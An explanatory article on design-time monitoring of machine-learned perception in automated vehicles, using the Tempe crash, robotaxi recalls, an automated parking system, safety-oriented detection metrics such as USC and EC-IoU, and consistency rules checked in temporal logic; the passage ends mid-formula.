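# Design-Time Monitoring of Machine-Learned Perception: Finding Faulty Behaviour Before Deployment

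## What design-time monitoring is, with an automated parking system as the example

Design-time monitoring means running automatic checks on a machine-learned perception component while engineers are still developing it, so that they can find and repair likely failures before release. A perception component is the part of a vehicle, aircraft or robot that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby objects. The rest of the system uses this description to plan and act. An output that does not match the real scene is a misperception, and a misperception that can lead to harm in the situation is a hazardous misperception.

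### The Tempe crash and a later recall

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which was driving with an operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigators used the vehicle's recorded data.

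| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
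| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her early, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing her class, which disrupted its predictions of her movement. The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, some stationary and some moving with the traffic.

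The car could have stopped in time if its software had predicted the collision sooner. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how abruptly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop. It was more than 100 metres from the woman when radar first detected her, but little more than 20 metres away when the software first predicted a collision. The software then held off braking for another second, a pause Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

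The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, not the misperception, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's functional limits, including the inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during automated test drives, and the cars' cameras recorded continually, so Uber probably had footage of comparable scenes before the crash. Afterwards, Uber re-ran the Tempe scene in simulation with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran that simulation itself, on a scene whose outcome it already knew, so the result is weak evidence about the new software in general. It is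 better evidence that engineers can study this kind of fault on a computer, without endangering anyone.

The Tempe car was still a development vehicle, but perception faults also get through development and into service, as happened in 2026 at Zoox, which runs driverless robotaxis. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. That software had been on public roads since 23 April. On 20 June an empty robotaxi came upon a fire scene obscured by smoke and not closed off with cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox released corrected software on 15 July. Zoox found no other event of the kind in its review, but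 NHTSA, in a letter to developers about driverless vehicles that obstruct first responders, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to detect and handle them a functional insufficiency.

Some recalls of driving software have nothing to do with perception. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi detects a flooded lane, but on faster roads it may slow down without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) leaves open whether perception was at fault, attributing a series of collisions with chains and gates to the way the system detected the object or the way it responded. The vehicle's behaviour on the road does not distinguish between these two explanations, so somebody has to check the perception component's output directly.

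### What a perception component puts out

The most common perception component in this field is the object detector. For each frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep), it outputs a list of detected objects. Each entry has a bounding box, a class from a fixed set, such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The bounding box is a rectangle around the object in the image or, for a 3D detector, a box in space with a position, a size and a heading.

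Developers set a threshold and discard entries that score below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.42. Her entry is discarded, which causes a false negative, a real object missing from the output. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps her entry, but it may also keep a poster of a person that scored 0.35. That is a false positive, an object in the output that does not exist in the scene. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce false negatives but add false positives, and raising it can do the reverse. Changing the threshold does not correct an object's class, which was the problem in Tempe, or the position of its box.

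A high score also does not mean that the entry is correct. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists overconfidence among the basic safety problems of neural networks. An overconfident network can give a wrong output a high score, so the score alone cannot be used to detect failures.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

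A programmer who writes a function for braking distance can state what it must return for any speed, test a few values, and read the code to see why the others should also be correct. Developers can't do this with a learned detector. They show it examples, and training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit. They can require the detector to find every pedestrian within ten metres, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Ferreira and colleagues point out that learning from examples leaves the limits of what the model can do unclear, and that engineers have great difficulty tracing why it gave a particular answer.

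The next obstacle is the number of possible scenes. Just ten properties of a scene, such as lighting, rain, the pedestrian's clothing and the position of a parked van, give almost ten million combinations if each can take five values. Driving until the rare combinations turn up is also impractical. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites an estimate that a highly automated vehicle would need at least 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate safe operation without a fatal accident. A thousand cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about fifteen years to cover that distance, and the developers would change the software many times during those years.

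A test also needs ground truth, the correct description of the scene. For real recordings, people usually create it by drawing boxes by hand, but a test fleet records far more than people can label. A simulator provides ground truth automatically, because the program that places the pedestrian has her exact position. However, rendered images differ from real ones, so a detector may pass in simulation and fail on the road, or the reverse.

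Good benchmark results do not show that a perception model is safe to deploy. When Ferreira and colleagues surveyed the field, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, correctly classified about 91 per cent of test pictures, which came from the same source as its training pictures. This average also does not show which errors occurred or how dangerous they would be. Some objects, moreover, belong to none of the model's classes. The survey's example is a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained without a dog category, which therefore cannot classify the dog correctly.

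Ferreira and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that measures taken before release are often not enough, and that critical systems need a runtime monitor, which observes the component in operation and can trigger a safe reaction. Esen and Liao agree that runtime monitors are needed, but they also use monitors during development.

### The automated parking system

Hasan Esen and Brian Hsuan-Cheng Liao of the car supplier DENSO built their system in FOCETA, a European Union research project on engineering autonomous systems with learned components. The use case is automated valet parking. A driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a parking bay and returns to a pick-up zone on request. They expect this to be among the first commercial functions at Level 4 of the standard automation scale, where the system drives without needing a person to take over.

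Parking suits a first attempt because the car is slow and can reach a safe state by stopping. Engineers can also define its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the system has to work, in unusual detail. The ODD here includes lanes at least 3 metres wide for one-way traffic and 5 metres otherwise, no snow or ice, and a forward speed of at most 2.8 metres per second, about 10 km/h. At that speed, braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² stops the car in a little under 0.6 metres. Safety then depends almost entirely on whether the car detects a person in time. Detecting people is the hard part in a car park, where they come out from between vehicles and behind pillars, and their movements are difficult to model.

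Esen and Liao arrange the development platform in three layers. One test scene shows how the layers connect. Two pedestrians walk out from the parking bays. The one nearer the car blocks its view of the other, who steps into the car's path.

The top layer is verification and validation management. Engineers describe the scene in words, take ranges for its parameters from the ODD, and derive concrete scenarios with specific values, which they store in a database. This layer also contains the safety goal, that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still, and the requirements that follow from it, such as how accurately the detector must locate pedestrians. Some software tools search the requirements for gaps and contradictions. Others translate them from everyday language into a formal one such as Signal Temporal Logic, so that a computer can check conditions that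 extend over time, such as whether full braking follows within a set delay whenever a pedestrian is too close.

Esen and Liao place design-time monitoring in test management, the middle layer. It watches individual components during their development to identify potentially faulty behaviour in advance and improve the design. It also watches simulated runs of the whole system to steer further tests towards critical scenarios. Esen and Liao do this steering with OpenSBT, an open-source tool from the research institute fortiss. OpenSBT gives every completed run a score, such as the distance between car and pedestrian, and uses the scores to choose the next values to try. If a run in which the second pedestrian steps out early ends in a near miss, the search tries similar timings and walking speeds until it finds a collision or exhausts its budget.

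The two aims need different checks, since a component fault and a system failure can each occur without the other. A detector can lose a distant pedestrian for three frames without affecting the car's path. A car that brakes too late can also hit a pedestrian whom the detector located perfectly. Someone who counted only collisions would miss the detector's fault in the first case and might wrongly blame the detector in the second.

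The bottom layer, the test platform, contains the runtime monitors and the system under test, which in this project is a complete simulated car in a simulated car park. A virtual camera supplies images, a learned 3D detector turns them into an object list, planning software sets speed and steering, and a model of the vehicle's dynamics computes the resulting motion. The geometric path planner receives the true positions of obstacles from the simulator, and only the automatic emergency braking uses the detector's list. A misperception can therefore change the car's behaviour only through braking, whereas in a car without access to the true positions it could also distort the planned route.

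*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report published on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, lists five technologies for requirements and modelling, five for design-time testing and five for runtime monitoring or enforcement, all integrated for a single parking scenario. It gives no figure for the faults they found.

### The same monitor in development and in operation

In principle, many monitors can run either before or after release. *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, in which Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues present the FOCETA project's method, describes engineering as alternating between two phases, design with virtual testing and deployment with operation, and makes monitoring an integral part of both. The phases differ in the information available to a monitor and in what follows from an alarm.

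Ground truth is available during development but not once the car is in service. The simulator provides it for every simulated frame, and human labels provide it for part of the real recordings. Engineers can use the labelled recordings to measure how often a monitor's alarms are correct, then run the monitor over the much larger unlabelled part to select frames to inspect.

A check on a finished recording can also use the frames that come after the one it is checking, which a runtime monitor does not yet have. If the detector recognises a pedestrian at ten metres, the check can trace her back through the earlier frames and flag those in which the detector missed her. The check also has more time. Esen and Liao's requirements limit the duration of each cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and a runtime monitor has to produce its result early enough for the car to react. A check that runs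 overnight on a server can spend minutes on one frame or use a model far too large for the car.

The largest difference may be in the consequences of a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly objects to one correct frame in a thousand. A car that processes ten frames a second and brakes at every alarm would stop needlessly about every 100 seconds, which passengers would not accept. Over 100,000 recorded frames, the same error rate leaves an engineer with about 100 images to dismiss, which is a morning's work. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that stops for every sensed object, which is too conservative because it reduces the system's availability too much. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was a response to the same problem. A team can use a far more sensitive setting during development, but there is still a limit, since engineers who dismiss hundreds of false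 alarms will start to dismiss real ones.

In operation, a system meets real scenes, including ones nobody thought of, and no amount of computing time at design time can replace them. A design-time monitor can only flag a fault in a scene that somebody has recorded or simulated. If no test set contains a smoke-covered fire scene without cones, for example, the monitor can't flag a fault in how the system handles one. Esen and Liao therefore hold that design-time measures alone can hardly assure a system fully in a changing world, and they use what runtime monitors record in the next round of design.

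Esen and Liao list their own perception monitor, FuzzOD, among both the design-time monitors of the test management layer and the runtime monitors of the test platform. It compares the detector's output with a separate estimate of depth and motion. In the trial they describe, FuzzOD acted as a runtime monitor. They placed unknown objects such as animals in the car park, and the detector usually failed to recognise them. FuzzOD raised its risk estimate and passed it to another module, which stopped the car. Because the parking system existed in simulation, the developers also found this weakness in the detector before any release. They do not report how many such objects they tried, how often FuzzOD raised a false alarm, or how many faults it or any other monitor on the platform uncovered during development.

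## Defining which perception errors count as faults

No detector places its boxes to the exact centimetre, so under the strictest definition almost every frame contains a misperception. Engineers must therefore decide which deviations count as faults before they build a monitor. They usually start with what the whole vehicle must not do, then work out what the perception component must deliver to prevent it.

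### From the safety goal to a requirement

The parking system's safety goal is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. Nobody can check this goal on a single camera image, because it concerns the car and not the detector. Esen and Liao therefore derive a requirement on the detector, UC-AVP-01. Within D_safety metres of the car, the detector must report pedestrians with a position error of at most E_detect metres, a large enough box and the correct velocity. Given ground truth, a program can check all of this frame by frame. Another requirement, UC-AVP-05, is that the brake must apply fully when a detected pedestrian is within D_safety metres and the time to collision is below T_safety seconds. Esen and Liao leave D_safety, E_detect and T_safety open, so engineers have to supply the values.

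D_safety starts with the braking distance of a little under 0.6 metres, but the car keeps rolling while the software confirms the detection and the brakes respond. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of accidents with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, counts a person as perceived only after three consecutive frames, to avoid false alarms. If the parking system does the same at ten frames per second, confirmation takes 0.3 seconds. Assuming another 0.2 seconds for computing and brake response, the car covers 1.4 metres at its top speed of 2.8 m/s before it starts braking. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.3 metres before the car stops. Adding a position error of 0.5 metres brings D_safety to about 3.7 metres, more than six times the braking distance.

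The detection also has to last. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires the detector to reach a stable confidence while the vehicle is still farther from the object than its stopping distance, because a sudden drop in confidence could make the software release the brakes too early. How much a gap matters depends on the tracker, the software that links detections across frames and keeps objects in memory for a while. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a single miss is harmless, but the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. The controller in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tolerated gaps less well. When the vehicle ahead vanished from its perception for more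 than 0.4 seconds in simulated motorway driving, the controller treated it as a new object on its return and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions followed in 27.3 per cent of runs. A tracker can also bridge gaps only for objects that have already been detected, so it doesn't help with a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a pillar.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a full set of requirements for an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system, built in a simulator and designed for speeds up to 70 km/h. Its detector must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar gives a time to collision below four seconds, which at top speed means from 78 metres. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians and misplace the others by at most 50 centimetres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it may not miss any pedestrian more than once.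 If misses were independent, this last limit would require a miss rate near 3 per cent, because a detector with a 7 per cent miss rate would meet it in only about 96 per cent of sequences.

SMIRK's developers checked the four seconds against braking distances but adapted the percentages from earlier publications. Those percentages set how many misses are acceptable, which braking physics cannot determine. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) derives the permitted rate from a risk budget. It multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous scenario occurs, that the component then produces a harmful sequence of errors, and that this sequence ends in a crash. Suppose a team accepts one such crash in ten million parking manoeuvres, and a pedestrian steps in front of the car in one manoeuvre out of a hundred. If the team assumes that every harmful sequence ends in a crash,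 the detector may produce such a sequence in at most one out of 100,000 of these encounters.

Converting that figure to a miss rate per frame requires knowing whether misses are independent or occur in runs. If misses are independent and occur in 7 per cent of frames, the probability of nine in a row is about four in a hundred billion. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame. But if the cause is the reflective surface of an oncoming car, the error recurs in every frame, and nine misses in a row become quite plausible at the same average rate.

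### Why mean average precision is a poor safety measure

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises the detector's precision for one class as the confidence threshold falls and recall rises, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A reported object counts as real if the evaluation program matches it with a ground-truth object. Some benchmarks match objects by how much their boxes overlap, while nuScenes, a public dataset of labelled road-traffic recordings, uses the distance between the boxes' centres.

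Suppose two detectors each miss ten of 1,000 pedestrians, the first at 60 metres and the second at 3 metres. They can have the same mAP, although only the misses at 3 metres violate UC-AVP-01. Ten scattered misses also lower mAP as much as ten in a row, and once a box has matched, mAP does not depend on whether it lies too near or too far. Half of the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) is mAP, and the other half reflects errors in the position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes of matched boxes. Even so, placing a pedestrian a metre too far away, which delays braking, lowers the score as much as placing her a metre too near.

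Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, tested how well such scores reflect danger. They connected several detectors to an automatic emergency brake in a simulation and compared each detector's benchmark score with its collision rate. The absolute correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for NDS, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Both scores carry some information about safety, but a developer who picked the detector with the highest mAP could easily get one that collides more often than a lower-scoring one.

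### Overlap, coverage and distance

Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Intersection-over-ground-truth (IoGT) divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone, so it measures how much of the real object the prediction covers.

For example, a parked car might have a true footprint of 4.0 by 2.0 metres, or 8 square metres. A predicted box of 4.8 by 2.4 metres around the same centre contains it completely. The boxes share 8 square metres and together cover 11.52, so IoU is 0.69 and IoGT is 1.0. A predicted box of 3.6 by 1.8 metres lies inside the true one and covers 6.48 of the 8 square metres, which gives 0.81 on both measures. The smaller box is more accurate by IoU, but the larger one is better for collision avoidance because the smaller box leaves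 a strip of the real car uncovered, and a planner could steer into it.

Liao and colleagues apply IoGT to the camera's view. They project the corners of both boxes onto the image, draw an upright rectangle around each set and calculate how much of the true rectangle the predicted one covers. A box that is too far away but also too large can cover the object in the image and still leave its near side exposed, so they add a distance term. For each box they take the point nearest to the vehicle and the leftmost and rightmost corners as seen from it. For each of these points, they calculate

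r = true distance / max(true distance, predicted distance)

The average distance ratio (ADR) is the geometric mean of the three values, that is, the cube root of their product. The full safety score, named USC for "uncompromising spatial constraints", is

USC = IoGT × ADR

It reaches 1 when the prediction covers the whole object in the image and none of the three points is too far away. A stricter pass-or-fail version also requires that the near sides of the two boxes do not cross, because a slightly rotated box can have its nearest point in a safe place and still leave a corner of the object uncovered.

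USC only applies to matched boxes, so it does not account for pedestrians the detector missed. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC over all classes to get mAUSC, then take the mean of mAUSC and NDS. In the emergency-braking simulation, this combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate. mAUSC alone had a correlation of 0.814, barely higher than that of NDS, so coverage seems to complement the conventional score rather than replace it. These figures come from several detectors in one simulated set-up, and the ranking might change in another.

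Once a prediction covers the object, USC cannot distinguish a tight box from a loose one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, propose a more graded measure, the ego-centric IoU ("ego" is the field's term for the vehicle that carries the sensors). Each point of the true footprint gets a weight, the distance from the vehicle to the footprint's centre divided by the distance to that point, raised to a power α. Points on the near side therefore weigh more than 1 and points on the far side less. Then

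EC-IoU = weighted shared area / (weighted true area + area of the prediction outside the true box)

With α = 0 this is ordinary IoU, and only a perfect match scores 1. The table applies the measures to the parked car, whose near end is 10 metres straight ahead. IoGT here refers to the footprint, as in the example above, not to the camera image.

| Predicted box | IoU | IoGT | ADR | EC-IoU (α = 2) |
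|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 2.4 m, same centre | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3.6 × 1.8 m, same centre | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| true size, 1 m too near | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| true size, 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

IoU is the same for a box a metre too near and a box a metre too far, but ADR and EC-IoU are lower for the box that is too far. The smaller box still scores higher than the larger one on EC-IoU, as it does on IoU but not on IoGT. A team choosing between these metrics has to decide whether leaving 20 centimetres of the car's near end uncovered is worse than reporting 40 centimetres of free road as occupied.

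On nuScenes, EC-IoU revealed a weakness in detecting trucks. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored 0.75 for trucks on IoU but 0.67 on EC-IoU, and the camera detector PGD scored 0.71 and 0.53. For pedestrians, the two measures hardly differed. Liao and colleagues suspect that detectors have difficulty covering the near side of large vehicles such as trucks.

### Training with the safety measure

Developers can also use these measures in training. A loss function expresses the model's current error as a number, which training then reduces. For the parking system's detector, Liao and colleagues used

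L = λ (1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ) L_acc

where L_acc is the usual accuracy loss and λ, here 0.2, sets the balance. They kept the accuracy loss because IoGT stops changing once the box covers the object, and from then on gives training no direction. After ten passes through the simulated parking images, the detector made about as many accurate predictions as one trained for accuracy alone, and fewer unsafe ones. Liao and colleagues also trained the same type of detector from scratch on a small part of nuScenes, in twenty passes. With the safety loss its accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated slightly more, but in the later passes it reached a similar mAP to the version trained for accuracy alone, and much higher scores on an earlier form of the safety metric.

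A loss based on EC-IoU gave less clear results at first. When Liao and colleagues used it to fine-tune PGD on KITTI, an older driving benchmark, average precision for cars rose from 14.48 to 18.45, with EC-IoU used to match the boxes. But fine-tuning with plain IoU already raised it to 17.95, so most of the gain did not come from the ego-centric weighting. For pedestrians, the score fell from 5.59 to 5.26, which they attribute to pedestrians being small and less common in the data (4,487, against 28,742 cars). These results were also the best of ten runs, not averages. In a car park, where the safety goal is about pedestrians, an engineer would need to check that class separately before relying on this loss.

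Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* because they averaged over repeated runs. With α = 4, the combined score of mAUSC and NDS rose from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR, another camera detector. They also added the loss to SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, although its NDS dropped from 52.43 to 51.46. A team that selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The test used nuScenes recordings, in which other road users cannot react to the planned path, so it does not establish how many collisions the change would prevent on the road.

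### Boxes that are too large

A box that filled the whole car park would have an IoGT of 1. Real errors are smaller, but a box that extends half a metre too far to the side can make a person standing beside the lane appear to be in it, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. ADR also fails to catch errors that cause unnecessary braking, since a box that is much too near still scores 1.

Liao and colleagues discourage oversized boxes in three ways. The accuracy term in the loss pushes the predicted box towards the object's true size, NDS includes a size error, and the denominator of EC-IoU grows with the predicted area outside the object. None of these sets a limit, but *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets a threshold for how much larger than the object a box may be before its score falls.

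Engineers can also measure the needless braking itself. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the "false speed reduction" of a phantom object as the time it persists multiplied by the average braking it requires. A phantom that lasts one second and requires braking at 3 m/s² gives a false speed reduction of 3 m/s, enough to stop the parking car from its top speed. For a missed object, the paper uses the hardest braking the object would have required in any frame where it was missed. Engineers can then compare both kinds of error by what the vehicle has to do.

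How much needless braking is tolerable depends on the vehicle. The hazard analysis in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates missing a pedestrian as more severe than braking needlessly, but notes that the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and cannot counteract a false emergency stop. In a driverless car park, nobody can compensate for a miss, and a sudden stop from 10 km/h is far less dangerous than one from 70 km/h. This favours generous bounding boxes, within limits. The parking system's safety goal does not set those limits, because a car that never left the drop-off zone would satisfy it. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for how often the car may stop without cause.

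### Defect classes

Once engineers have a measure, they can sort the deviations it reveals. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow a scheme from software testing, where a defect class is a recurring kind of deviation, such as division by zero. A defect model is a concrete instance of the class. It separates the inputs that cause wrong behaviour from the rest, which helps testers decide where to look for defects.

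For machine-learned components, Sahu and Carlan distinguish performance defects from data defects. Performance defects appear in the output and include false negatives, false positives (they count a misplaced box for a real object as one), low accuracy in a particular class and poor robustness to unfamiliar inputs. For the parking detector, UC-AVP-01 suggests a finer division into missed pedestrians, boxes too far from their true position, boxes too small and wrong velocities. USC covers position and size but not velocity, so velocity needs a separate check.

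A data defect is a shortcoming of the data set, such as a missing weather condition, and it can hide a performance defect. Sahu and Carlan demonstrate this with a network that marks railway tracks in images. They listed properties of the scenes and found that the data covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs, but their list did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's mean IoU, calculated over pixels, fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. In a second case, artificial snow raised a recognition network's miss rate for stop signs from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent. Real fog and snow may affect the networks differently, so these figures justify collecting real images of such weather but do not predict the error rate in it.

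### Counting every error or only the hazardous ones

Salay and colleagues include only hazardous misperceptions in the safety argument. They describe these as patterns that combine a driving scenario in which the vehicle could cause harm with the sequences of errors that would make it do so. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left at a junction. If the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames, or misjudges its position, the car may turn into its path. The same errors about a vehicle far down the road may have no effect.

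From each pattern, they derive a list of harmful single-frame errors, such as a missed vehicle within 20 metres, and count how often these occur in test data from that scenario. If 20 of 1,000 frames contain one, the estimated rate is 2 per cent, and their formula for the sampling error gives an upper bound of 3.1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one, which makes it unreliable for very rare errors. If no errors occur in 1,000 frames, it gives an upper bound of zero, whereas an exact calculation gives nearly 0.5 per cent.

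Other criteria for hazardous errors are simpler. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* counts a miss as hazardous if the missed object lies within a marked region of interest in the image. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* counts a miss as hazardous if the object is closer than the safe following distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving.

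Counting only hazardous errors ties the result to the safety goal and keeps engineers from working for weeks on distant objects that never affect the car. But whether an error is hazardous depends on the whole vehicle as well as the detector. If the operator doubled the car park's speed limit, the braking distance would quadruple, and misses that had been harmless would become hazardous even though the detector had not changed. A good detector also makes few hazardous errors, so engineers have little to learn from. Missing a pedestrian at 30 metres because of her dark coat is harmless when the car is parking, but the same weakness may cause a miss at 3 metres in a scene that nobody has recorded.

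During development, a team can use different counts for different purposes. It can log every misperception with its distance, duration and object class, and search the full log for causes. It can then apply the hazard criterion when it sets priorities or tests the detector against the requirement. If the speed limit or the tracker changes later, the team can sort the same log again under the new criterion. The designers of a runtime monitor, however, have to settle on a criterion before release, because each alarm may stop the car.

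## Writing consistency rules that need no labelled data

Measures such as mAP and EC-IoU need ground truth, which most test recordings lack. Engineers can still find faults in these recordings by looking for outputs that contradict each other. If a detector reports a parked car in one frame, nothing in the next and the same car again in the third, either something briefly hid the car or the detector missed it. A consistency rule is a condition that correct outputs should satisfy, for example that objects do not vanish for a single frame, change class or jump across the scene, and a program can usually check it without ground truth.

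### Rules as short programs

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, write these rules as short functions called model assertions. The name comes from software, where an assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs. A model assertion takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, with zero meaning no violation found. The score only needs to rank the alarms, so it can be a count of the objects in each frame that break the rule. An engineer can then inspect the frames with the highest counts first.

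To catch flickering, the function gives each new box an identifier, passes it on to the matching box in the next frame, and tracks whether the object with that identifier is present. The engineer chooses a time T, and the object may switch between present and absent at most once in any window of T seconds. A car that drives into view switches once, which is allowed, but one that disappears and reappears within T seconds switches twice and triggers an alarm. The function can also compare attributes, so it raises an alarm when an identifier's class changes from car to truck.

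Kang and colleagues tested four rules for detecting vehicles:

| Rule | Raises an alarm when | Lines of code | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| flicker | an object vanishes and returns within T seconds | 60 | 96% |
| appear | an object exists for less than T seconds | 35 | 88% |
| multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| agree | the lidar and camera detections do not match | 28 | 98% |

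They ran the flicker and appear rules on video from a street camera, with a detector trained on still photographs, and the agreement rule on nuScenes. For each rule they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong. Two further rules, for television news and heart recordings, were right in all 50 cases. Across all the rules, precision ranged from 88 to 100 per cent. Because the samples are small, even a rule with no false alarms among 50 could plausibly be wrong in about 6 per cent of its alarms. The line counts include helper functions, such as the one that calculates how much two boxes overlap.

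Flicker and appear scored below 100 per cent because of mistakes in matching boxes across frames. In two of the 50 flicker alarms and six of the 50 appear alarms, the detector was right and the matching step had confused two objects. When Kang and colleagues counted these mistakes as errors too, both rules reached 100 per cent. An engineer who finds a flicker alarm should check the identifiers before blaming the detector.

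The rules also caught errors the detector made with high confidence. For each rule on the street video, Kang and colleagues took the ten errors with the highest confidence scores, and some scored higher than about 94 per cent of all boxes. A flickering object has no box in the frame where it is missing, so they averaged the scores of the surrounding boxes. A team that inspected only low-scoring outputs would have missed these errors.

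A rule can also miss errors that its name suggests it would catch. The example code for sensor agreement counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. If only the camera reports a pedestrian, the count stays at zero, so the engineer needs a second check that counts the camera boxes that overlap no lidar box. An alarm from either check shows that at least one of the two detectors is wrong, but not which one.

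Kang and colleagues intended their rules for operation as well as development, but had not thoroughly tested them in systems that must react in real time. The flicker rule works with a delay, because it can confirm a gap in detection only when the object reappears. By then, a car in service has already been driving without detecting the object. The delay doesn't matter on a recording, where the engineer can mark the exact frames in which the object went undetected.

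### From code to a formal language

A function in a programming language can express almost any rule, but readers have to work through the code to learn what the rule requires. This makes it awkward for a car maker and a supplier to agree on what a detector must do. In a formal language, each rule is a formula with one exact meaning, and the same program can check any formula against any recording.

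Signal Temporal Logic, which Esen and Liao use for requirements on the whole parking system, suits a fixed set of signals such as speed and braking force. A detector's output is not a fixed set, because the number of objects can change from frame to frame. To handle this, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), introduced in 2018, adds ways for a formula to refer to "every object in this frame" or "some object in this frame", and to store a moment so that it can compare an object with its own state at a later time.

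In 2019, the Viterbi School of Engineering at the University of Southern California described an early trial in which its researchers and others at Arizona State University ran TQTL rules over raw driving video to test two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. The rules, which they called "sanity conditions", needed no human labels. Most violations came from missed or misclassified objects. One detector mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian when the cyclist was seen from behind and the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. The detectors also often reported objects that were not there.

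TQTL can compare classes and scores but cannot express how boxes are positioned relative to each other. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats each box as a region. A formula can take the intersection or union of two regions or measure their area, so a rule can require that an object's box overlaps its box in the previous frame, or that every 3D box contains at least one lidar point.

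### One requirement, checked on six frames

One of their requirements concerns classes. A newly detected object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. In STPL, with slightly simplified notation, it reads:

□ ∀a@x. [ (C(a) = 0 → P) ∧ (C(a) > 0 → Q) ]

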